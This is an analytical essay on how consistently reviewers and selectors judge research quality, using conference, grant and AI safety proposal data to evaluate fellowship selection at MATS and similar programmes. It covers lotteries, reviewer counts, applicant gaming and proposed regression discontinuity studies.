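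Expertise does not guarantee agreement either. In the Norwegian data, reviewers whom funders chose for their subject knowledge disagreed about 15% more than panel members did. Correcting for how generous each reviewer usually was would have reduced disagreement by only 1.5%. Most of the disagreement was about particular applications. Hesselberg and colleagues estimate that the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach a reliability of 0.75.

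### Two committees reading the same papers

Much empirical alignment work is machine learning research, and machine learning has unusually good data on how often reviewers agree. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, had two independent committees both review the same submissions, about a tenth of the total. The committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of 166 papers, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

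The 2014 organisers, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, later split each review score into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + reviewer's usual generosity + reviewer's personal view of this paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so after correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores was personal to the reviewer.

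This model appears to overstate how much separate committees agree. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.50, the average scores of two committees of three should correlate at 0.75, but the actual figure was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence compare the 0.55 directly with the 0.50, which applies to single reviewers. One possible reason for the gap between 0.75 and 0.55 is that reviewers on the same committee discussed the paper and influenced one another. A correlation of 0.55 between committees implies that the scores of two reviewers on different committees would correlate at only about 0.29.

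The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. If the 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews are excluded rather than counted as agreements, the disagreement rate is 27%. Again, a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

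The two committees agreed least about the top papers. One picked 29 for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Random picks would have overlapped by about one paper. The committees also considered broad interest, so their picks weren't purely judgements of quality. A fellowship that takes the top 5% of applicants is trying to make similar distinctions.

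Discussion hardly helped the committees agree. Their average scores correlated at 0.575 before reviewers discussed the papers and the authors' replies, and at 0.586 afterwards. The organisers later showed some of the senior reviewers the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two had disagreed. In 48% of the responses, the senior reviewer called the paper a borderline case with no real dispute. In 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

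Even perfect agreement would not show that reviewers were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree completely if both ranked papers by their number of references, so they also compared reviewers' scores with later citations. Among the rejected papers they could trace, those with higher scores tended to get more citations, but among 414 accepted papers the correlation was only 0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.10. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

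Range restriction explains some of that contrast. A validity of 0.30 among all submissions would shrink to about 0.15 among the top 23%, which is at the edge of the margin of error. So the reviewers may have had some ability to recognise good papers, but probably not much.

Machine learning's rapid growth doesn't seem to have made review committees disagree much more. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public reviews from another conference, ICLR, to estimate that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers between 2017 and 2025. An apparent rise over those years was mostly due to changes in which papers authors withdrew.

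### How often safety researchers agree about proposals

The best evidence on agreement in alignment comes from a test of AI models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs, and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, while another human researcher would match them an estimated 77% of the time.

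Baig and colleagues had an AI model write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. They recruited ten empirical safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, from MATS and the research centre Constellation. Four researchers scored each set of three proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

Each "correct" answer comes from one researcher, who had to be strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and to have scored them at least two points apart. To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues used scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person, drawing one at random for each proposal. The two scores in a pair therefore often came from different people. Leaving out ties, the proposal with the higher score matched the answer in 77% of 85 pairs.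 The figure was 83% when one other researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 pairs had such a researcher.

So 77% is the rate of agreement on pairs chosen because one person had a clear and confident preference. Before discussion, and counting every level of confidence, the rate was 53% in 370 comparisons, barely better than guessing. We can convert this into a correlation between two judges. If scores follow a normal distribution,

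chance of agreeing on a pair = ½ + arcsin(correlation) / π

and 53% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. The uncertainty in a sample of this size stretches to 0.25 or a little beyond.

The table compares this with agreement in other fields. The NeurIPS figures are estimates for single reviewers, worked out from the committees' averages.

| What the judges assessed | Correlation between two judges | Highest validity a perfect predictor could show against one judge |
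|---|---|---|
| Journal manuscripts (Bornmann and colleagues) | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Norwegian grant applications (Hesselberg and colleagues) | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| NeurIPS papers, 2014 (Cortes and Lawrence) | about 0.29 | 0.54 |
| NeurIPS papers, 2021 (Beygelzimer and colleagues) | about 0.3 | about 0.55 |
| AI safety proposals, before discussion (Baig and colleagues) | about 0.1 | about 0.3 |

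The last row probably makes safety researchers look more divided than they are. One AI model wrote all the proposals, and the researchers compared three answers to the same question, so the differences in quality may have been small. They also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and one reader of *TASTE* objected that this isn't enough time to form a considered opinion. But all ten were empirical researchers from two closely connected organisations, and a panel that included people who work on agent foundations would probably have disagreed more.

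Discussion alone did not help here either. Across all confidence levels, agreement with outside researchers was 53% before discussion and 49% after. It was higher only when researchers were strongly confident, at 59% before discussion and 68% after, and the difference between those two figures could easily be chance. Confidence seems to have been a more useful signal than discussion, so it is worth recording when a judge is unsure.

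A predictor could match a judge's answers more often than the 77% rate at which two judges agree. If each pair has a right answer and two equally accurate judges make independent mistakes, each must be right about 87% of the time for them to agree 77% of the time. A predictor that was always right would then match either judge in about 87% of pairs. But the study can't show whether the judges' answers are right. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal* that *TASTE* uses experts' preferences as its standard, not how the research turned out.

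### Whether MATS streams want different things

At MATS, the same applicant can look strong to one stream and weak to another. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares 25 streams' rankings with the composite score and reports correlations from −0.60 to 0.88. MATS suggests that streams with low or negative correlations are either noticing something the composite doesn't capture or ranking on noise.

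A third possibility is that the streams don't differ in how closely they follow the composite. Each one ranked only 5 to 24 people, and with five people a random order gives a correlation of −0.60 or lower about one time in six. The average correlation, weighted by the number of people ranked, is 0.15. If every stream had a true correlation of 0.15, the standard statistic for differences between streams would be about 24. Its actual value is 24.9, so chance can account for the whole spread.

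Samples this small can't rule out real differences either. The true correlations could vary with a standard deviation of about 0.3 and still produce results like these fairly often. The rankings also cover only people a stream wanted, which narrows the range and lowers the correlations.

Larger samples do suggest that different groups of streams select for different skills. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups streams by type of research and estimates how each part of the composite affected an applicant's chance of appearing on a stream's list. The table converts these estimates to odds ratios, so a value of 2 means that an applicant one standard deviation stronger in that skill had twice the odds of being listed.

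| Streams | Applicants analysed | Research skills | Machine learning engineering | Software engineering | Mathematics | Soft skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 325 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 335 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| AI control and oversight | 325 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

MATS gives no margins of error, and most of these differences could be chance. The difference in mathematics is probably too large for that. (The accompanying text describes control and oversight streams as strongly averse to mathematical skill, but the estimate is slightly positive.)

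This doesn't necessarily mean that the streams disagree about what good research is. An interpretability mentor may need a mathematician and still accept that a colleague needs a software engineer. A programme can handle these different needs by matching people to streams and judging each fellow by what their stream needs. It's harder to handle a mentor who thinks the other stream's research is not worth doing.

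### How MATS chooses its mentors

At MATS, mentors choose the fellows, so whoever chooses the mentors has a large influence on which schools of alignment grow. For the winter 2024–25 programme, 87 people applied to be mentors and wanted 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to have 80 fellows. MATS describes its approach as a "chain of trust" in which it chooses advisers, the advisers' ratings largely determine who becomes a mentor, and the mentors choose fellows.

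The 12 advisers came from research non-profits, AI companies, policy think tanks and grant-makers. Most rated only the applicants in areas they knew, on a scale from 1 to 10, and declared any conflicts of interest. The median applicant got four ratings. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more. It also chose some who averaged between 5 and 7 to keep a variety of research, partly to offset biases that the advisers might share. In neglected areas, it gave extra attention to specialists' ratings.

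This guards against the problem of averaging a whole panel's scores, because a candidate from a small school of thought doesn't have to win over everyone. But it relies heavily on MATS's judgement about which areas are neglected. It also makes averages hard to compare across areas, since different people gave the scores. If the advisers in one area think highly of everyone who works in it, that area's applicants will pass the cutoff more easily.

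Six advisers worked on interpretability and six on AI control or related testing, but only one worked on agent foundations (some worked in several areas). The results don't suggest that advisers simply favoured their own areas. MATS accepted 7 of 24 applicants in interpretability (29%), compared with 11 of 18 in oversight and control (61%) and 6 of 15 in the track that includes agent foundations (40%). These numbers are small, and the applicants may have differed in quality between tracks.

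Critics replied to MATS that outsiders couldn't check a chain of trust from summary statistics about anonymous advisers. MATS had promised the advisers anonymity so that they would rate people frankly, but it later named ten of the 12 with their consent. Readers can tell from the names which schools were represented, but not how any adviser voted.

### Judging the researcher apart from the agenda

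An assessor who thinks a line of research is useless or harmful may mark down a newcomer for wanting to pursue it. If the same assessor later rates the newcomer again, this bias will also make the assessor look more accurate than they are.

Suppose an assessor's judgement of applicants' skill correlates at 0.4 with their later research skill. The assessor also gives equal weight to whether applicants share their agenda, which is unrelated to skill. The combined score would then correlate with later skill at only 0.28. But if the assessor goes on to mentor the fellows and again weights skill and shared agenda equally when rating them, the score would correlate with those ratings at 0.70. This is an extreme case, but even a mild preference for a shared agenda would lower the first correlation and raise the second.

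Mentors can reasonably give some preference to applicants who share their research agenda. A mentor has ten or twelve weeks with a fellow, and someone who doubts that the project is worth doing will probably do it less well. That is a reason to reject the applicant from that mentor's stream, but it doesn't predict what they would achieve elsewhere.

Assessors could focus on skills that are useful in any school of thought, such as reasoning clearly, designing experiments that answer the research question and noticing flaws in one's own results. This seems more feasible when assessing newcomers than senior researchers, whose choice of agenda is a large part of their record.

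The discussions in *TASTE* give this idea some support. According to Baig and colleagues, 37% of disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, the text or task was unclear, or a researcher didn't know about earlier work. Better instructions and more time should reduce these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalise, which an experiment could sometimes settle. Only 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and tractability. A panel drawn from rival schools would presumably disagree more often about these weights.

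In practice, asking for separate marks doesn't guarantee separate judgements, as the possible halo effect in MATS mentors' ratings suggests.

Part of research taste can be measured without judges. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, people and AI models get a machine learning problem and decide which experiments to run, while a separate AI agent writes the code. The score depends on how good the results are and how much computing they took, so a rival school can't dispute it. But participants don't choose the problem, and the schools disagree most about which problems to work on.

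## What follows for fellowships and hiring

Selectors can't remove most of the errors in their judgements, but they can choose which errors to risk and use methods that make errors less harmful or easier to discover.

### The cost of each kind of mistake

A selector can accept someone who then does poor work, or reject someone who would have done well. If a wrong acceptance costs C and a wrong rejection costs R, accepting an applicant is worthwhile when

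chance of success > C / (C + R)

The ratios in this table are only illustrations, but the order is probably right.

| Decision | What a wrong acceptance uses up | What a wrong rejection loses | C : R | Accept if the chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short course | A seat in a discussion group | Possibly the person's only route into the field | 1 : 9 | 10% |
| Fellowship | About three months of a mentor's attention | A researcher, or some months of their career | 1 : 1 | 50% |
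| Permanent job | A year or more of senior supervision | The gap between this candidate and the next best | 3 : 1 | 75% |

A place on a fellowship is expensive. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* offers each fellow $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, or about $30,000 over ten weeks, before housing, meals and travel. The mentor's time is harder to replace than the money. But a bad choice does less damage in a fellowship than in a permanent job, because the fellowship ends on a set date, while managers often put off dismissing permanent staff.

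Rejections do less harm at later stages. A newcomer rejected from an introductory course may never return to the field, whereas an excellent candidate turned down for a job can usually find other work in it, and the employer loses little if the runner-up is nearly as good.

The formula assumes that the programme can add or remove places. When the number of places is fixed and good applicants are plentiful, each wrong acceptance also keeps out someone better, so wrong acceptances and wrong rejections rise and fall together. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have capacity for. If selectors leave a place empty because the next applicant scored slightly below the last one admitted, they are relying on a difference too small for their scores to measure.

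Selection also takes up applicants' time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) includes one person who applied to MATS for winter 2026, recorded 22 hours of work and got no offer. Applications to individual streams took 13 of those hours. If all 804 people who reached the last stage in summer 2026 had spent 22 hours each, the total would be about 17,700 hours, or nearly nine years of full-time work. An extra test has to improve selection enough to justify the time it takes applicants.

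### A minimum bar and more readers

A test with a validity of 0.3 can screen out weak applicants but can hardly separate the strong ones. A programme should therefore use its cheap tests to set a low bar and ignore small score differences above it. A short course may need no other selection.

The bar can be in the wrong place without anyone finding out, because nobody sees the people below it. MATS could have checked for this in summer 2026 by sending the streams a random sample of the applicants it had cut, without saying which ones they were. If the streams had reviewed 60 of these applicants and ranked none, MATS could have been about 95% confident that the streams would have ranked fewer than 5% of the other applicants it had cut.

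For applicants who clear the bar, extra readers are probably the best use of staff time. If two readers' scores correlate at 0.3, averaging the scores of four readers gives a reliability of 0.63 and raises validity from 0.30 for one reader to 0.44. Three extra readings of 800 applications, at 15 minutes each, would take 600 hours, but a programme could cut this to 150 hours by limiting them to the 200 applications nearest the cut-off.

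Using more than four reviewers per application may add little. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes a study of 280 grant applications in which the reviewers' average score predicted the funding board's decision with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for a single reviewer. There was no material gain beyond four reviewers. The study did not test whether scores predicted how the research turned out. Reviewers should score independently before they talk. Wang also cites an experiment in which two panels scored the same 65 proposals, and their scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores.

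### Different criteria for different streams

If every programme uses the same score, an applicant it underrates gets rejected everywhere. Peng and Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* models many organisations relying on one algorithm and compares this with each making its own evaluation.

Suppose five streams each have places for 5% of the same applicants, and any score they use has a validity of 0.3. If they all use one shared score, together they take the top quarter of applicants on that score, which includes 44% of the top tenth of performers. If each stream uses its own score, and the errors are unrelated, they find 52% of the top tenth, because another stream may rate highly someone whom the first underrates. If they average the five scores and take the top quarter, they find 65%. Real assessors share some of their errors, so both gains would be smaller in practice.

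Separate criteria are therefore better than averaging unless the streams are looking for the same thing. At MATS, interpretability streams gave far more weight to mathematics than the others did, so a single score across all streams is a compromise. It makes sense for several people to score each applicant against one stream's needs, and for other streams to keep their own lists.

Some research funders go further and let a single enthusiastic reviewer overrule a panel. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer one such vote, often called a golden ticket, since 2017. Wang tested the idea on 10,625 papers that ICLR, a machine learning conference, rejected between 2017 and 2024. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers, choosing the extra ones by average score would have yielded papers that ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than choosing those with one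 unusually keen reviewer. The keen reviewers' favourites did about as well as rejected papers chosen at random.

Reviewers in this study had no golden tickets, and a reviewer with only one to use might choose more carefully. Wang could also trace citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a lone champion as a sign of hidden talent. A mentor who takes someone everyone else rejected has a better justification, because the mentor knows what the project needs and will bear much of the burden if the choice is wrong.

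### References and staged trials

Programmes should ask referees to rate candidates on a fixed form, with questions about what they saw the candidate do. "Did this person drop a failing approach without being told to?" is harder to answer with general praise than "How good is their research taste?" Ratings from a mentor who has rated many fellows are especially useful, because readers can see how generous that mentor usually is.

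Employers want mentors to write such evaluations at the end of each fellowship, but using them for hiring could make them less reliable as evidence. A mentor who knows that a low mark may keep a fellow from getting a job will hesitate to give one, and programmes also look better when their fellows get hired. MATS could keep one set of ratings confidential to check its own selection, and let mentors write references separately.

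A fellowship can also serve as a trial for the next stage. MATS's extension works this way, but it turns away only about one in five fellows who apply. If the mentors' judgement has a validity of 0.5, keeping the top 80% raises average performance by about 0.17 standard deviations, while keeping the top half would raise it by 0.40. But keeping only the top half would also turn away 16% of the best tenth of fellows, compared with 3% when keeping the top 80%. MATS's generous rule makes sense if losing one of the best fellows is much worse than funding another six months of support. An employer choosing whom to keep permanently should be stricter.

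### Applying again

About a quarter of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of new ones. It attributes most of the gap to the earlier stages and concludes that the streams did not judge the two groups very differently.

In MATS's own figures, returning applicants did better than new ones. On the empirical track, 49% of returning applicants reached the last stage, compared with 31% of new ones. Of those who reached it, streams ranked 25.9% of the returning applicants and 14.6% of the new ones, although the two groups had nearly the same average composite score (2.51 and 2.44). So slightly more than half of the overall gap arose when the streams made their choices. Returning applicants may have improved, or people who came close the first time may be more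 likely to try again. MATS could separate these explanations by linking each person's old and new scores, but on its form it asked only whether they had applied before.

Reapplying helps because some selection errors won't recur. In the earlier model, someone in the top tenth has a 12% chance of a place. If the errors were independent each time, three attempts would raise the chance of getting at least one place to 32%. The true gain must be smaller, since a weak CV or an unfashionable research interest will count against the same person each time. MATS now runs three fellowships a year, so a rejected applicant doesn't have to wait long to try again, though each attempt may take another 22 hours.

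Programmes could reduce that burden by carrying over scores from earlier rounds. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests telling people when they have met the bar and letting them go straight to the second round of a similar programme. These changes would take little effort. But if programmes share scores as well as names, they will start to make the same errors, so it would be better to pass on only the fact that someone came close.

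### Drawing lots near the cut-off

If selectors can't tell which of two applicants is better, they might as well choose at random. Many research funders now do this, including the Swiss National Science Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the funder supports the best proposals, rejects the worst and draws lots among those in the middle.

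In 2022, the British Academy, which funds humanities and social science research in the UK, began a large trial of awarding small grants partly by lottery. Its Fellows check whether each application is good enough, and a lottery then chooses among the roughly 60% that pass. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose by about 70%, from around 600 a round to more than 1,100. In the 2025–26 round, the British Academy funded 244 applications, or 19%, so an application that passed the check had roughly a one in three chance of being funded.

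Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage made up 13% of applicants and 11% of winners before the lottery trial, and 19% and 17% during it. Most of the increase among winners therefore came from a change in who applied. The lottery may have encouraged them to apply, but the figures don't show that the old reviewers treated them much less favourably. The academy's chief executive says in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) that rejected applicants also seem to accept the outcome more readily.

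Nobody yet knows whether the research is better or worse. The academy extended the trial to 2028 partly because three years was too short to find out.

A fellowship can be much more selective than the academy, so it shouldn't copy the academy's design exactly. With 2,200 applicants, 110 places and a score with a validity of 0.3, the top scorers would perform on average 0.62 standard deviations above the pool's mean. Drawing all 110 at random from the top 60% would reduce that to 0.19. Wang likewise found that ranking rejected papers by average score beat drawing lots among all of them.

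A narrow lottery barely lowers a cohort's expected performance. Suppose the programme admits the top 60 applicants and draws the other 50 from the next 100. The fellows chosen by lot would be expected to perform about 0.03 standard deviations worse than the fellows strict ranking would have chosen instead, which lowers the average for the whole cohort by less than 0.02. The lottery also produces 50 winners and 50 losers who differ only by chance, and comparing them is the best available way to learn what the fellowship does for people.

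The design has two flaws. A clearly weaker applicant can win while a stronger one loses, which *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) treats as a violation of a basic requirement. A small difference in score can also change an applicant's odds too much, since the applicant in 60th place is certain to get in while the one in 61st has an even chance. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* proposes lowering the odds gradually as scores fall, which reduces both problems. Analysts can still compare winners with losers as long as the programme records everyone's odds.

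### Does tougher selection attract people who game it?

The calculations so far leave out any effect the test has on how applicants behave. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, and Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure (the organisation behind the forum LessWrong), disagreed about this in the comments on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). Kidd had argued for growing the field quickly, and said that grant-makers and programmes such as MATS could keep their standards high to guard against falling quality.

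Habryka replied that they couldn't. People whom a field attracts and then rejects may feel cheated of resources they deserve, and some will learn what assessors look for and imitate it, which makes every signal less informative. In the worst case, capable groups try to make the field's judgement worse. Habryka compared this to a market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones and come to distrust every seller.

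Kidd answered that MATS had raised its standards with every programme and felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower them. Its acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% if only applicants who completed every stage are counted. Its acceptance rate for mentors had fallen from 100% to 27%. Mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all "consistently increased".

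Habryka thought it obvious that the median MATS fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts, and said that half of the fellows could not explain why AI might be an existential risk. Habryka did not accept the falling acceptance rate as evidence against this, because growing pressure from people optimising for admission would also lower the rate. Habryka found the rising mentor ratings more interesting, but thought MATS might have recruited more mentors who wanted machine learning skills and then found fellows who had them, and wanted to see the ratings for each mentor separately.

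Kidd agreed that this was basically right about the mentors but thought it was a good thing, because they increasingly needed people who could carry out experiments. Kidd rejected the claim about existential risk, citing personal experience of the fellows. Kidd also compared MATS with SPAR, a remote, part-time programme that had accepted about three times as many people, and expected SPAR's participants to have less impact on average. Habryka did not dispute that, having never claimed that MATS's selection was worse than choosing at random.

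Habryka is right about the acceptance rate, since a thousand hopeless applications would lower it without changing who gets in. The coding scores are also weak evidence. They barely predicted mentors' ratings, and we would expect scores to rise without predicting much if people were preparing for the test. In MATS's records, mentors' ratings also did not rise steadily over cohorts 6 to 9.

Gaming would have to be severe to outweigh the benefit of greater selectivity. With a validity of 0.3, fellows from the top 33% of a pool would average 0.33 standard deviations above its mean, and those from the top 4.3% would average 0.64 above it. For the second group to be no better than the first, the validity would have to fall to about 0.15. Differences in preparation, if unrelated to ability, would cause that only if they added nearly three times the scores' original variance. A drop of 0.31 standard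 deviations in the average quality of applicants would also cancel the gain, and that is easier to imagine in a field that has become fashionable.

The other evidence in the thread consists of impressions. Someone who attended cohorts 4 and 8 thought quality had declined slightly, but also remembered more very weak fellows in cohort 4. Another commenter suggested that the first cohorts had used up the supply of people who had cared about AI safety for years, which would explain Habryka's observation without any gaming.

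Much of the dispute between Kidd and Habryka is about what counts as a good researcher. A cohort can become better at running experiments and worse at explaining why they matter, so both could be describing it correctly. Their disagreement about whether applicants game the selection process is easier to test. If applicants are learning to imitate the signals that selectors look for, application scores should predict later performance less well with each cohort, though MATS's samples are too small to show a gradual decline.

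In *Tell people as early as possible it's not going to work out* (2025), Habryka advises judging early whether someone fits a community, because people who invest years in a group before it excludes them can become its worst enemies. Commenters doubted that anyone could reliably spot these people early. Habryka replied that it is usually obvious and pointed to LessWrong's moderation log. One commenter found that, apart from user bans, almost everything in the log concerned low-quality content, and that the banned users' early posts usually gave little warning. Bad posts are much easier to recognise than a newcomer who won't become a good researcher. A programme can follow a weaker form of this advice by rejecting people before they have spent 22 hours applying and by not implying that persistence will eventually get them in.

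### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026, Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, examined what 17 talent programmes had published about their results, including MATS, BlueDot Impact, SPAR and the Anthropic Fellows programme. None had published a comparison group, a randomised trial or any follow-up of rejected applicants. Programmes that discussed their impact relied on asking participants.

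Only two programmes had given the response rate for the survey behind their claims. One had published a full cost per outcome, and none had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began. Thomas-Walters did not blame the programmes, which are mostly small and busy, but pointed out that they already have scores and contact details for hundreds of rejected applicants.

The audit covers only public documents. Kidd replied that the funder Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. However good those investigations may be, other programmes can't learn from them and applicants can't check them. Kidd also supported an independent evaluator for AI safety and said that only a conflict of interest prevented funding one.

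### What a regression discontinuity study would measure

Thomas-Walters proposed a study that programmes could run on records they already hold. It would compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, as research on grants has done.

1. Before looking at any data, the researchers choose an outcome, such as working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure.
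2. They collect application scores and cut-offs from past rounds, after dealing with consent and data protection.
3. They look up what admitted and rejected applicants did next, using public sources such as LinkedIn and conference proceedings. Ideally, the person recording the outcomes doesn't know who got in.
4. They plot the outcome against the score, fit a line on each side of the cut-off, and measure the jump between the two lines where they meet it.
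5. They pool the results of several programmes, because most are too small to study alone.

In its simplest form, with the same slope on both sides, the fitted model is

outcome = a + b × (score − cut-off) + effect × admitted

where "admitted" is 1 for people who got in and 0 for everyone else. The effect is the jump. The slope, b, shows how much the outcome improves with the score among people who were treated alike, so it is b that reflects the validity of selection. The table gives made-up results for two programmes, as the share of people later working in the field.

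| Programme | Well below the cut-off | Just below | Just above | Well above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score is useless | 40% | 40% | 55% | 55% |
| Score is informative | 20% | 40% | 55% | 75% |

Both programmes raise the chance of working in the field by 15 percentage points for applicants near the admission cutoff, so both studies would report the same effect. Yet only the first programme could sensibly replace its selectors with a lottery. A large effect at the cutoff shows that the fellowship helps marginal applicants, which is useful for deciding whether to add ten places, but it doesn't show whether the programme picked the right people.

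To measure a score's validity, a programme needs outcomes for rejected applicants across the whole range of scores. None of them attended, so the fellowship's effect can't distort the comparison, and their scores vary nearly as much as those of all applicants. If a programme admits the top 5% on a score with a validity of 0.30, the correlation among those it rejected is still about 0.27. An 80% chance of detecting that correlation requires a random sample of about 105 rejected applicants, compared with hundreds of fellows. If the outcome is yes-or-no and only one in ten achieves it, the required sample of rejected applicants rises to about 310. MATS rejects several times that many in a single round.

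Such a study would have weaknesses. Some rejected applicants will have joined other fellowships, and if high scorers did so more often, the score will look more predictive than it is. The study would also show which people do well without the programme, and they may not be the people who do well with it. A job in AI safety is also a poor measure of research quality. But with only a few hundred people to assess, a programme could pay researchers from rival schools of thought to judge each person's best piece of work without seeing the original scores.

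### Kidd's objections and the shortage of data

Another commenter went further than Thomas-Walters and suggested that MATS randomise entry among its best applicants for one round. Kidd doubted that this was worth doing, for three main reasons. First, mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and they would resent having someone assigned to them. Second, the most important results, such as new organisations and influential research, take 6 to 18 months to appear after a fellowship. Third, Kidd expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, and argued that even one slightly weaker cohort could therefore do serious harm, especially by wasting the best mentors' time.

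Thomas-Walters replied that the last point favours the retrospective study, which would not randomise anyone, impose a fellow on a mentor or weaken a cohort. The delay also matters less for that study, because people who applied in 2024 have already had their 18 months. Kidd had also said that MATS mainly tries to speed up careers that might have happened anyway. Thomas-Walters answered that time to a first job is easy to measure and would suit the design.

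The objection about mentors is a good one against a lottery that ignores their wishes. But a mentor with two places could name four people they would gladly take, and MATS could pick two of them at random. Mentors who disliked the idea could opt out. The expected loss from such a narrow draw is so small that it probably wouldn't waste much of anyone's time.

Statistical power is a more serious obstacle. In summer 2026, MATS put 63 people on its waiting list. Comparing them with the 63 lowest-ranked people who got offers would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference in employment of about 25 percentage points, and would often miss smaller effects. A proper discontinuity study needs about four times as many people as a randomised trial, because score and admission are so closely related within a narrow band of scores that their effects are hard to separate. Detecting a 15-point jump would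 take roughly 700 people on each side of the cutoff. MATS also has no single cutoff, since each stream ranks its own applicants, and some people on the waiting list may later get in.

Pooling data from several programmes would make effects easier to detect, though it would obscure differences between the programmes. A lottery is more efficient, but one with 50 places would still detect only effects larger than about half a standard deviation. Combining three such rounds would lower that threshold to about a third of a standard deviation. Anyone running these studies should report the range of effects consistent with the data, because an inconclusive result from a small sample could easily be mistaken for evidence that a fellowship doesn't work.

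One commenter, who works for another programme, objected that the study looks at the wrong people. The commenter thought that the best three participants in a cohort of 15 often matter more than all the others combined, and that those three are well above the cut-off. Thomas-Walters answered that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make more difference to applicants near the cut-off. Either could be right, and a discontinuity study can't show which. Following rejected applicants would at least show how many people of that calibre the programme had turned away.
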